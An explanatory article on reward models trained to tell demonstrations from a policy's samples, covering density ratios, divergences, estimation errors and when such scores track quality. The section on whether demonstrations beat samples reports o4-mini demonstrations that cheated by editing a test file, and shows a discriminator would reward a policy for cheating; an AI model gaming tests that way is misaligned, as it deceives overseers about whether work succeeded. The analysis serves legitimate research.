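# Reward models that learn to detect machine-generated text instead of judging quality

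## How a classifier of demonstrations and samples becomes a reward

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers use this number to train a language model to produce responses that score high. Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a person or another model has marked the better of two responses. A second kind learns from two groups of responses, one written by people or a stronger model and the other by the model being trained. Developers train a classifier to tell the groups apart and use its score as the reward, so a response scores higher the more it resembles the first group. The method comes from imitation learning, the study of how machines can acquire a skill from recorded examples, and researchers have applied it to large language models since 2024.

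### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this process in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and collecting rewards. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. The model is the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response, so a policy is also a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. This description still lacks a reward. A game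 of Go ends in a win or a loss, but advice about a stained shirt has no such result, so someone has to construct the reward from data.

Developers who have demonstrations (responses by the person or stronger model they want their model to imitate) usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which needs no reward. SFT adjusts the model's weights to make each token of a demonstration more probable, given the prompt and the demonstration's earlier tokens. Roboticists call the same procedure behaviour cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes its weakness: the cloned policy has trained only on situations the expert visited, so a small mistake can take it into an unfamiliar situation, where it does worse. Similarly, a language model trained with SFT learns to continue the demonstrator's text, but when it is used it has to continue text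 it wrote itself.

SFT also doesn't provide a separate score for new responses. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) want a reward for this reason. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, they argue that SFT reproduces the expert's outputs but recovers no objective that anyone could inspect, optimise or use for selection.

Developers mainly use a reward for best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, they draw N responses to the same prompt from the policy, score them and keep the one with the highest reward. The model's weights do not change, and only the order of the scores matters. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually add a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability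 distribution is from another. The training objective is then the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence between the policy and a fixed reference model, often the checkpoint where training began. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model, and setting beta to zero removes the penalty. Errors in the reward matter far more in reinforcement learning because it can make very rare kinds of response common, whereas best-of-N can only choose among responses the policy already produces.

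### Where the labels come from

To train a reward model on preferences, a developer shows an annotator two responses to the same prompt and records which one the annotator prefers. The usual statistical model, Bradley-Terry, gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other. The developer fits this model to many comparisons and uses the score as the reward. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) lists the drawbacks of this method. The labels are noisy, partly because both responses normally come from the same model and can be hard to rank. Asking annotators throughout training is expensive. The Bradley-Terry assumption may not hold, and some data, such as medical records, cannot go to outside annotators.

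The demonstration recipe labels each response by its source instead of asking an annotator to compare responses. Every demonstration gets the label 1, and every sample, meaning a response generated by the policy, gets the label 0. The policy can generate as many samples as computing time allows. Judgement is still needed earlier, to choose whose responses to collect. For instance, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, took human stories from a Reddit writing forum and kept those with high comment scores before training.

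Demonstrations can come from people or from another language model. Damani and colleagues used human stories and human fixes to faulty programs. Wiliński and colleagues, despite their title, used responses from two language models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and Sun and van der Schaar used GPT-4. A classifier trained on model-written demonstrations separates one model's text from another's. Its successes and failures may not carry over to human text, which differs from a model's output in other ways.

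### The recipe on one prompt

Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The demonstration, written by a person, is "Blot it, don't rub. Then salt and cold water, and wash it before it dries." The policy's sample starts with "Great question!" and a comment that wine stains can be tricky, followed by five numbered steps. The first step is to rub the stain hard with hot water.

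1. The developer labels the person's answer 1 and the policy's answer 0.

2. A discriminator, the classifier whose score will serve as the reward, takes the prompt and one response and returns a number D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the response is a demonstration. In Damani and colleagues' set-up the discriminator starts as a copy of the language model with a classification layer on top. Before training it has no basis for telling the answers apart, so let D be 0.5 for both.

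3. Training lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For a demonstration the loss is −ln D, which grows as D falls towards 0; for a sample it is −ln(1 − D), which grows as D rises towards 1. At the start each answer contributes 0.69. Santana illustrates a partly trained discriminator with scores of 0.9 for the expert and 0.3 for the learner, and with those values the two losses shrink to 0.11 and 0.36.

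4. The developer now holds the discriminator fixed and uses it on new responses from the policy. Santana takes −ln(1 − D) as the reward. A response with D = 0.3 then earns 0.36, and one with D = 0.7 earns 1.20, so a reinforcement learning update makes the second more probable.

5. The developer can stop there, with a frozen discriminator, or label the improved policy's responses 0 and train the discriminator again. In Santana's illustration this second round brings the score of the improved response down from 0.7 to 0.5. The policy then trains against the refitted discriminator, and the two steps alternate.

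In practice, the classifier trains on thousands of demonstrations and thousands of samples, and the details vary. Wiliński and colleagues use the logarithm of D as the reward, while Damani and colleagues use D itself. Both rewards increase with D, as does Santana's, so best-of-N returns the same response under all three. The choice matters more in reinforcement learning, because the formula determines how much the reward rises for a given increase in D. *GLARE* (2026), a method for forecasting how meetings continue, changes the classification task slightly by training its discriminator to rank one positive response above several samples from the current policy. It also collects no separate preference labels.

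With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, the trained discriminator approximates the density ratio, which is the probability of a response under the demonstrator divided by its probability under the policy that supplied the samples.

### From image generators to language models

The idea began with image generation. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) trained two neural networks against each other. A generator produced images, and a discriminator estimated the probability that an image came from the training data. Statisticians had long used two-sample tests to decide whether two sets of data came from the same source, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the method as using such a test as a training signal. In theory, training ends when the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator,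 unable to tell generated images from real ones, assigns every image a probability of 0.5.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied adversarial training to behaviour. Their method, GAIL, trains a classifier to separate an expert's actions from a learner's, and uses reinforcement learning to make the learner's actions look like the expert's. They used the opposite labels, with high scores for the learner, so the policy minimises the score as a cost. They tested GAIL on nine simulated physical control tasks, with demonstrations from expert policies they had trained on each task's true cost function. On the hardest task, teaching a humanoid body to move, GAIL matched the expert's performance with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60 percent of it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep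 Learning Era*, treat GAIL as the seminal adversarial method. They distinguish imitation, which learns how an expert solves a task, from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the reward that explains the expert's behaviour. Language model researchers borrow from both because they often want a policy and a reusable reward.

An image generator can learn from the discriminator which small changes to its pixels would look more real, but a text generator can't adjust its words this way because there is usually no word slightly different from a given word. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the generator as a policy and uses the discriminator's probability of "real" as the reward for a finished sequence. To assign rewards to earlier tokens, it completes each partial sequence several times and averages the resulting scores. In a test on Chinese quatrains, with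 human poems as the demonstrations, 70 experts judged which of 60 poems a person had written. They took SeqGAN's poems for human work 54 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for poems from a model trained by ordinary likelihood training and 60 percent for the real poems. The test was small, with only twenty poems from each source, each twenty characters long.

Later comparisons were less favourable to adversarial text generators. *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) summarises the criticism that many had looked good only because the likelihood-trained model they were compared with was run at a fixed temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are. At lower temperatures, that model offered a better balance of quality and diversity. Wu and colleagues suspected that weak discriminators were the problem, so they used pretrained models, with GPT-2 as the policy and RoBERTa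 as the discriminator, and again took human text as demonstrations. Human raters preferred TextGAIL's story endings in 60.5 percent of comparisons with a fine-tuned GPT-2, and GPT-2's in 23.4 percent. TextGAIL also did better at writing sentences from given concepts, but raters showed no significant preference on two tasks without a prompt. *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (2022) observed that adversarial methods had still achieved neither the popularity nor the improvements in text that they had in images.

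Large language models already produced fluent text after likelihood training, so developers turned to the approach for a reward to use in further training. Sun and van der Schaar proposed in 2024 to derive one from demonstrations, avoiding the cost and noise of preference labels. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained language models on reasoning tasks using only rewards inferred from an expert's examples. Damani and colleagues combined automatic checks with a discriminator trained on human patches, because a patch can pass every test and still be a wholesale rewrite that no programmer asked for. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trained a judge alongside the policy from reference answers, without a task-specific checker or labels marking which of the policy's answers were correct.

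### Origin and quality

Ho and Ermon could check the outcome of imitation against each task's true cost function, which their discriminator never used. Advice about a wine stain has no such function. Developers care about the quality of the response, meaning how well it serves the purpose they have in mind, regardless of who wrote it, but the labels 1 and 0 record only authorship.

Sun and van der Schaar described the resulting problem in 2024. The demonstrator is never the model in training, so their responses differ in many ways that are unrelated to what users want, such as particular verbs and response formats. Because the classifier is trained to tell the two sources apart, its score may depend on these differences instead of the features that make a response good, and a policy trained against that score may then be optimized for the wrong thing. A source cue is a feature that reveals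 who produced a text but has no bearing on its quality.

In the wine example, the demonstration gives advice that works and the sample gives advice that would spread the stain. But the demonstration is also shorter, has no greeting and uses no numbered list, and a discriminator could lower its loss by using any of these differences. More data would remove the accidental differences, but the greeting would remain if the policy greets nearly everyone and the demonstrators greet almost no one. The greeting would then be better evidence of origin than the advice, which the policy sometimes gets right. Sun and van der Schaar point out that preference training is less prone to this error because both responses come from the same model. If that model opens every answer with a greeting, both responses in each comparison have one, so the greeting cannot help predict which answer the annotator chose.

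## What the classifier estimates: a density ratio

When a discriminator is trained on the labels 1 and 0, its output approaches a value given by an exact formula. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula for image generators in 2014, and the same derivation applies to text.

### The optimal discriminator

Fix a prompt and one possible response, y. Let p(y) be the probability that the demonstrator gives this response and q(y) the probability that the policy gives it. If the developer trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and samples, y turns up with the label 1 in proportion to p(y) and with the label 0 in proportion to q(y). Each appearance as a demonstration adds −ln D(y) to the loss, and each appearance as a sample adds −ln(1 − D(y)). The total contribution of y is therefore proportional to

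−p(y) ln D(y) − q(y) ln(1 − D(y)).

A discriminator flexible enough to give every response its own score can minimise this expression for each response separately. The slope of the expression with respect to D is −p/D + q/(1 − D), which is zero when qD = p(1 − D). Solving for D gives

D(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y)).

The expression is convex in D, so this point is its minimum. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the same proof for models that generate text by gradually removing noise, and shows that the solution is essentially unique.

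Dividing D by 1 − D gives the odds that y is a demonstration, which equal p(y)/q(y), the density ratio. The logarithm of the odds is called the logit:

ln(D(y) / (1 − D(y))) = ln p(y) − ln q(y).

Neural classifiers usually compute the logit and convert it to a probability in the last step, so the log density ratio is the network's raw output. Sun and van der Schaar use it as the reward.

The demonstrator might produce the advice to blot the wine stain and use salt and cold water, in one exact wording, 6 times in a billion, and the policy 2 times in a billion. Both probabilities are tiny because any exact wording is improbable, but the factor of one in a billion cancels, so D is 6/8, or 0.75. The odds are 3 to 1, and the logit is ln 3, or 1.10. The average loss on this response is 0.56 at D = 0.75, compared with 0.69 at D = 0.5 and 0.65 at D = 0.9. At D = 0.9, the loss is large for the one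 appearance in four that comes from the policy, which raises the average.

Unequal class sizes shift the classifier's output. With eight samples for every demonstration, the response appears three times as a demonstration for every eight times as a sample. D falls to 3/11, or 0.27, and the logit to −0.98, which is ln 3 − ln 8. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) corrects for this by multiplying the odds by the number of samples per demonstration. The logit shifts by the same amount for every response, so the shift doesn't affect best-of-N, or reinforcement learning when the logit is the reward. It does affect reinforcement learning when the reward is D or ln D, because the same shift in the logit changes high and low scores by different amounts. Damani and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping one randomly chosen sample from each group of eight.

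### Training on pairs gives the same ordering

A developer can also pair each demonstration with a sample for the same prompt, label the demonstration as preferred, and fit the Bradley-Terry model as if an annotator had chosen it. The resulting score is again the log density ratio, even though the procedure looks like preference training.

Suppose a pair consists of responses a and b. The chance that the demonstrator wrote a and the policy wrote b is proportional to p(a)q(b), and the chance of the reverse is proportional to p(b)q(a). The odds that a is the demonstration are therefore p(a)/q(a) divided by p(b)/q(b). Bradley-Terry sets the logarithm of these odds equal to the difference in scores, s(a) − s(b), so the best fit is

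s(y) = ln p(y) − ln q(y) + c,

where c can be any number and can differ from prompt to prompt. If the blotting advice has a density ratio of 3 and a chatty answer has a ratio of 1/2, the fitted model gives odds of 6 to 1 that the blotting advice is the demonstration. Wiliński and colleagues state the result in this form: with a rich enough class of scores, the optimal score orders responses by the log density ratio. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) proves a close relative, in which a classifier has to pick the one true item from a set of candidates. There too the optimal score is a log density ratio plus a constant that cancels. GLARE's ranking task is of this kind.

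Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It scores a response as beta times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. When developers use demonstrations as the chosen texts and policy samples as the rejected ones, a text counts as "preferred" only because the demonstrator wrote it, and an ideal fit of this score orders responses by the same density ratio.

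Methods that share an optimum can still produce different results. Wiliński and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,000 demonstrations from GPT-5.1, using either DPO or a discriminator's reward. A judge model preferred the DPO policy to the starting model in 46.9 percent of decided comparisons, and the discriminator-trained policy in 72.1 percent. When both began from an SFT checkpoint, the figures were 82.0 and 85.8 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because the methods also differed in their inputs and training data. The discriminator received only eight measured properties of each response, including a helpfulness score from another model, and Wiliński and colleagues refitted it during training while the DPO pairs stayed fixed.

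### A score relative to one policy

Only p and q appear in the formula, so a response's score can change while the response stays the same. Suppose training makes the policy give the blotting advice 24 times in a billion instead of 2, while the demonstrator's rate stays at 6. The density ratio drops from 3 to 1/4 and the logit of a refitted discriminator drops from 1.10 to −1.39, even though following the advice removes wine as well as it did before.

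The developer therefore chooses part of the reward by choosing where the samples come from. Sun and van der Schaar consider contrasting GPT-4's demonstrations with samples from either the initial model or the model after SFT. They also consider labelling the SFT model's responses 1 and the initial model's responses 0. That classifier estimates how much SFT raised the probability of a response, and GPT-4's probabilities no longer appear in the ratio. Storing old samples also changes the ratio, though less obviously. *TAD* (2026), a method that trains a robot's policy to imitate a stronger teacher policy, trains its discriminator on the latest four batches of the learner's behaviour, so the q in its ratio is a blend of recent policies.

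An answer can also have a high ratio even if demonstrators rarely give it. Suppose demonstrators and the policy both recommend salt in 30 percent of their answers. Salt then has a ratio of 1 and a logit of 0. If demonstrators recommend vinegar in 3 percent of their answers and the policy does so in 0.1 percent, vinegar has a ratio of 30 and a logit of 3.4. Best-of-N would pick the vinegar answer over the salt answer, although demonstrators recommend salt more often, because vinegar better distinguishes them from the policy.

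When the two distributions match, D is 0.5 and the logit is zero for every response, even if a third of the responses from each source recommend scrubbing the stain with hot water. The formula has no term for whether the stain comes out. *TAD* accordingly describes the reward as a measure of "learned teacher-likeness, not ground-truth task success". The score can be related to quality only through the differences between p and q.

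### Four ways to turn D into a reward

The reward can be the logit, ln D, −ln(1 − D) or D itself. These four rewards treat extreme responses differently, and training a policy on each one reduces a different divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. KL(a‖b) is the average of ln(a/b) over responses drawn from a, so swapping a and b generally changes its value. In the table, m is the equal mixture of demonstrator and policy, (p + q)/2, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m).

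| Reward | Range | Value when p/q = 1/1000 | Value when p/q = 1 | Value when p/q = 1000 | Divergence the policy reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(D/(1 − D)) | unbounded in both directions | −6.91 | 0 | 6.91 | KL(q‖p) |
| ln D | below 0, no lower bound | −6.91 | −0.69 | −0.001 | KL(m‖p) |
| −ln(1 − D) | above 0, no upper bound | 0.001 | 0.69 | 6.91 | Jensen-Shannon |
| D | between 0 and 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.999 | KL(p‖m) |

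The last column assumes that the developer fits D to its optimum, holds it fixed for one small policy update, and then fits it again. While D is fixed, making a response slightly more probable changes the average reward in proportion to that response's reward. The update therefore reduces the divergence whose derivative with respect to q(y) is minus the reward, up to a constant and a scale factor. For plain D, that divergence is KL(p‖m), whose derivative with respect to q(y) is −p(y)/(p(y) + q(y)), which equals −D(y). Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, established the general rule for image generators and used it to show that ln D reduces KL(m‖p), which they call the softened reverse KL.

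Other papers pair the same rewards with different divergences. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, pair ln D with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which corresponds to −ln(1 − D). Damani and colleagues pair D with the Vincze-Le Cam divergence, the sum of (p − q)²/(p + q) over all responses. They substitute the optimal D into the average reward, which correctly describes that average. But the average depends on the policy both directly, through the responses it produces, and indirectly, through the refitted D. An update that holds D fixed accounts for only the direct effect. For the logit, the indirect effect is the same for every response and cancels, so the substitution and the fixed-D update both give KL(q‖p).

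The choice of divergence matters most when the policy can't match the demonstrator exactly. Suppose half the demonstrators recommend salt and half recommend soda water, and the policy recommends only salt. Sun and van der Schaar show that SFT minimises KL(p‖q), which is infinite in this case because the policy gives no probability to something demonstrators say. KL(q‖p) is only 0.69, and the other three divergences in the table are finite too, so a policy trained on any of these rewards can drop part of what demonstrators do for a finite penalty. But if the policy gives any probability to advice that no demonstrator would give, KL(q‖p) and KL(m‖p) are infinite, which is consistent with the logit and ln D having no lower bound.

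The reward's shape also has practical effects. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) note that −ln(1 − D) mainly encourages behaviour the policy underproduces, ln D mainly discourages behaviour it overproduces, and the logit does both equally. Damani and colleagues chose plain D because they multiply the reward by a correctness score of 1 or 0, so a negative reward could make a correct answer earn less than an incorrect one. They also wanted bounded rewards because extreme values make policy updates noisy. Wiliński and colleagues caution that the usual argument for ln D, that it gives a stronger signal early in training, concerns image generators that receive gradients through the discriminator and doesn't apply to sampled text.

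Chirra and colleagues tried to improve on these formulas. A language model proposed new functions of the density ratio, starting from known ones, and they trained a policy with each candidate to measure how closely the policy matched the expert. The best function they found outperformed the established ones on tasks not used in the search. All the tasks were simulated control problems and small video games, with ten demonstrations per task from a trained program, so the ranking may not hold for language models.

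### The exact ratio and the fitted one

The results above describe an optimal discriminator with unlimited data that can give each response any score. An actual discriminator is trained on thousands of texts, and in open-ended writing almost none of them occurs twice, so the training data don't show how often the demonstrator and the policy each produce a given answer. The discriminator has to estimate the ratio from other answers that share some features with that one, and the estimate depends on which features the network learns.

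The estimate gets worse as the two sources move apart, even though classification gets easier. Suppose the discriminator gives a demonstration a logit of 10. The loss on that text is about 0.00005. Raising the logit to 20 doubles the reward but lowers the loss by less than 0.00005, so the training data provide very little evidence about which value is right. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, use the term "density chasm" for cases where the classifier is almost perfectly accurate but its ratio is badly wrong. They demonstrated the problem with an extremely narrow bell curve and a broad one, using 10,000 samples and a classifier with a single adjustable parameter. The fitted value was far from the correct one. Because the classifier could represent the true ratio exactly and its one parameter was easy to search, the error came from sampling alone. Increasing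 the number of samples exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) gives an even simpler case. Two bell curves with variance 1 are centred at m and −m, so the true log ratio at a point x is 2mx. If the curves are far enough apart, a finite set of samples will probably have a gap between the two groups. A classifier can then keep lowering its loss by steepening its slope. Unless something limits the slope, it grows towards infinity instead of settling at 2m.

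Rhodes and colleagues found that the problem appeared once KL(p‖q) exceeded about 20 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. Whole responses can easily reach that level because the log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. An average difference of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 400 tokens. Their experiments did not include language model responses, and a pretrained discriminator may generalise better than the small classifiers in the toy examples. But near-perfect separation of demonstrations from samples is a reason to distrust the size of the scores. It also makes the ranking within a group of samples less reliable, since the discriminator can score all of them close to zero, and ranking them badly then barely increases its loss.

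Rhodes and colleagues proposed connecting the two sources through a chain of intermediate datasets, each blending them in a different proportion. A classifier estimates the ratio between each neighbouring pair, where the task is hard enough to be informative, and the product of these ratios estimates the original one. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that each classifier learns from its own intermediate data but then has to score the original data, which may be quite different. Rhodes and colleagues had acknowledged this mismatch and reported that it caused no problems in their experiments. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* reports that ordinary classifiers can give severely biased ratios when the classes are unequal or overlap poorly, and instead estimates a bounded quantity, 2p/(p + q), which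 never exceeds 2. This is twice the optimal D, so developers who use D as the reward already have a bounded target, though they still train an ordinary classifier to estimate it.

The discriminator's design adds errors that more data will not remove. Wiliński and colleagues used a logistic model on their eight properties, plus the properties' squares and pairwise products. This model can do no better than guessing once demonstrations and samples have the same averages for all these quantities, even if the texts differ in every other way. *TAD* trains its discriminator towards targets of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, a common way to limit overconfidence. With those targets, the optimal D lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so its logit lies between about -2.2 and 2.2. A response a thousand times more likely under the teacher then scores almost the same as one a million times more likely. The score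 still ranks responses in the same order, but it no longer equals the log density ratio.

Scores are least reliable for responses that neither source produces, such as an answer that repeats "cold water" two hundred times. Both p and q are practically zero for such a response and the training data contain nothing similar, yet the network still returns a number. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of methods from several sciences, describes such values as extrapolation rather than estimation. They matter for reinforcement learning because a policy that changes while the discriminator stays fixed becomes a third distribution, different from both p and q. With the logit as the reward, the policy's average reward is the average log ratio over this third distribution. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) studies this kind of average and derives fundamental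 limits on estimating it from samples alone.

Physicists who use classifiers to compare simulated data check the fitted ratio before relying on it. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) lists several such checks, which also apply readily to text. If the discriminator is calibrated and the classes are balanced, about three quarters of the held-out responses with D near 0.75 should be demonstrations. When the policy's samples are reweighted by their estimated ratios, they should reproduce the demonstrations' average length and other statistics. The ratio should also average 1 over the policy's samples, and several discriminators trained separately should agree. All of these checks use data from the original two sources, so they don't test whether scores are reliable on responses unlike either one.

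They also do not test whether the ratio is worth using as a reward. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) warns that a discriminator may use irrelevant artifacts to separate its two sources, and so reach a low classification error without estimating the ratio usefully. Better estimation solves only part of this problem, because a source cue such as the policy's habitual greeting changes p/q itself, so even a perfect estimate will reflect it.

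## When the density ratio agrees with quality and when it does not

Even a perfect estimate of the density ratio reflects source cues, yet policies trained on such scores have improved in several experiments, so the ratio must sometimes carry information about quality. A developer who treats it as a measure of quality is relying on three claims:

1. Demonstrations are better than the policy's samples.
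2. The features that separate demonstrations from samples are mainly the features that make a response better.
3. The features that separate the two sources also put the policy's own samples in the right order.

In one special case all three hold exactly. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive the policy that is best under the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty. If q is the reference model and r(y) the reward, that policy is

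π\*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof rewrites the objective as −β KL(π‖π\*) plus a constant, which is largest when π equals π\*. Now suppose that the reward is true quality, that the reference is the policy in training, and that the demonstrator happens to behave exactly like π\*. Then

ln p(y) − ln q(y) = r(y)/β − ln Z.

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so the log density ratio would rank responses by quality. But the formula also requires any two equally good responses to have the same ratio. The demonstrator could give good advice more often than the policy, but among equally good answers it would have to use the same verbs, greetings and numbered lists as often as the policy does. Human demonstrators don't match the policy's style this closely, and neither does GPT-4 when the policy is a small model from another family.

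The log density ratio is enough for a developer who only wants imitation. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, which concerns a type of generator used for images and video, shows that this ratio is the ideal reward for making a generator's outputs follow a target distribution. In the formula above, setting r = ln(p/q) and beta to 1 makes π\* equal to p. The policy would then reproduce everything the demonstrator does, including the mistakes, in the same proportions.

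### Are demonstrations better than samples?

Sun and van der Schaar wrote in 2024 that demonstration data "always enjoys higher quality and less noise" than preference data. Demonstrations from an expert or a much stronger model are usually better than a small model's own samples. In Damani and colleagues' story experiment, a GPT-5.5 judge preferred the policy's stories to human ones in only 2 percent of comparisons before training. Cai and colleagues report that GPT-5 preferred a 7-billion-parameter model's poems to those of expert humans in 1.2 percent of comparisons before training and 25 percent after.

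"Always" is too strong. Sun and van der Schaar themselves warn in their 2025 review that human behaviour may be suboptimal or inconsistent. They add that people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing one, so preference data can take a model beyond the ability of the people who supplied it. Labels based on origin can't do this, because they treat the demonstration as the winner even when the sample is better.

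A policy can also outperform its demonstrator. In the 2024 experiments, separate reward models used as judges scored a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on GPT-4's responses to harmful prompts higher than GPT-4. Sun and van der Schaar note that GPT-4 had refused some of the test queries, so the higher score may be weak evidence of greater ability.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three AI models and writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes to write short excerpts in the styles of 50 celebrated authors. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for the AI text (1 would mean no preference), while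 general readers preferred the AI text, with an odds ratio of 1.82. After ChatGPT was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, both groups preferred its writing to the human writing, with estimated win rates of 58 percent among MFA-trained readers and 70 percent among general readers. If a developer used the MFA-trained writers' excerpts as demonstrations, MFA-trained readers would judge them better than the prompted models' samples and general readers would judge them worse, but both groups would judge them worse than the fine-tuned model's samples.

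Demonstrations can also contain cheating. In one of Damani and colleagues' tasks, the policy must solve an arithmetic puzzle in code and return the solution along with the file that tests it. The demonstrations came from the model o4-mini, which cheated in 10 percent of them by changing the test file. If a policy cheats in 2 percent of its answers, cheating has a density ratio of 5. A discriminator used alone would then reward cheating until the policy cheated as often as the demonstrator.

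Even a demonstrator who is better on average may rarely write the best answer. Suppose the best reply about the wine stain begins by asking whether the shirt has been through the dryer, because heat sets stains. If this question appears in 1 percent of the demonstrators' answers and 5 percent of the policy's, it has a ratio of 1/5 and a logit of −1.61, while leaving it out has a logit of 0.04. If it appeared in only 0.2 percent of the policy's answers, its logit would be +1.61. With refitting, the reward encourages the excellent answer only until it is as common in the policy's answers as in the demonstrators', at 1 percent.

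### Do the separating features make a response better?

The best evidence that the density ratio can agree with quality comes from Cai and colleagues. Their discriminator is a language model, which they call a critic. It receives a question with an expert's answer and the policy's answer, and must either pick out the expert's or declare a tie. The critic earns a reward for picking the expert's answer, and the policy earns one when the critic picks its answer instead, with a smaller reward for a tie. Neither receives correctness labels for the answers.

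Training against the critic still raised accuracy. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines four numbers to make 24, a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 2.0 to 54.4 percent. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same data reached 40.7 percent, and reinforcement learning with an automatic checker reached 57.7 percent. On a broader set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 44.2 to 57.5 percent, while SFT slightly lowered its accuracy. The critic could hardly have produced these gains without using correctness as one of its features.

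The method suits mathematics better than it suits advice about laundry, because the critic sees the answers without the reasoning that led to them, which leaves less room for differences in style. On the mathematics problems, the full method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 29.6 to 41.3 percent. The model reached only 35.9 percent when the critic gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and 36.9 percent when the critic judged each answer alone. Part of the benefit therefore came from comparing answers with an expert's, which scoring a single response doesn't allow.

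Damani and colleagues had a less encouraging result when they trained a policy to repair faulty programs using only a discriminator that compared its patches with human ones. The policy learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but its patches didn't pass the tests any more often. Damani and colleagues explain that small edits are directly visible in the human patches, whereas correctness is only implicit.

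The exact density ratio would probably have done better than the trained discriminator. If nearly all the human patches pass their tests and half of the policy's fail, a failing patch has a ratio close to zero. An ideal discriminator would therefore have to identify the failing patches, and its score would serve as a test suite. The trained discriminator apparently learned to use edit size instead because that was easier. The same method also failed to raise accuracy much on the arithmetic task with the editable test file, although Cai and colleagues' critic had succeeded on a related puzzle. The tasks differ, and so do the discriminators. Damani and colleagues' discriminator outputs a score directly, without written reasoning or an expert's answer for comparison.

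The score can therefore fail to reflect quality in two ways. The classifier may fail to learn a quality difference that is present in the ratio, or the ratio itself may depend mostly on something else. Sun and van der Schaar expect the ratio to become less useful as the policy improves. SFT brings the policy closer to the demonstrator in the properties that developers want, but the two remain separate models with different habits. They therefore consider a discriminator even more prone to misuse when it separates demonstrations from the SFT model's samples than when it separates them from the initial model's.

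### Correctness and a stock phrase

A small example shows how the ratio combines quality with a source cue. Suppose responses differ only in whether they are correct and whether they contain the phrase "Great question!", which doesn't affect the value of the answer. The demonstrator is correct 80 percent of the time and uses the phrase 5 percent of the time. The policy is correct 60 percent of the time and uses the phrase 60 percent of the time. For both, correctness and the phrase are independent.

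Because correctness and use of the phrase are independent, their probabilities multiply and their log ratios add. A correct answer contributes ln(0.80/0.60), or 0.29, and a wrong one contributes ln(0.20/0.40), or −0.69, so being correct raises the log ratio by 0.98 nats. Leaving out the phrase contributes ln(0.95/0.40), or 0.87, and including it contributes ln(0.05/0.60), or −2.48, so leaving it out raises the log ratio by 3.35 nats. The last column of the table gives the log ratio with the two accuracies swapped, so that the demonstrator is correct 60 percent of the time and the policy 80 percent.

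| Response | Share of demonstrations | Share of samples | Density ratio | Log ratio | Log ratio with accuracies swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no phrase | 76% | 24% | 3.17 | +1.15 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, no phrase | 19% | 16% | 1.19 | +0.17 | +1.56 |
| Correct, with phrase | 4% | 36% | 0.11 | −2.20 | −2.77 |
| Wrong, with phrase | 1% | 24% | 0.04 | −3.18 | −1.79 |

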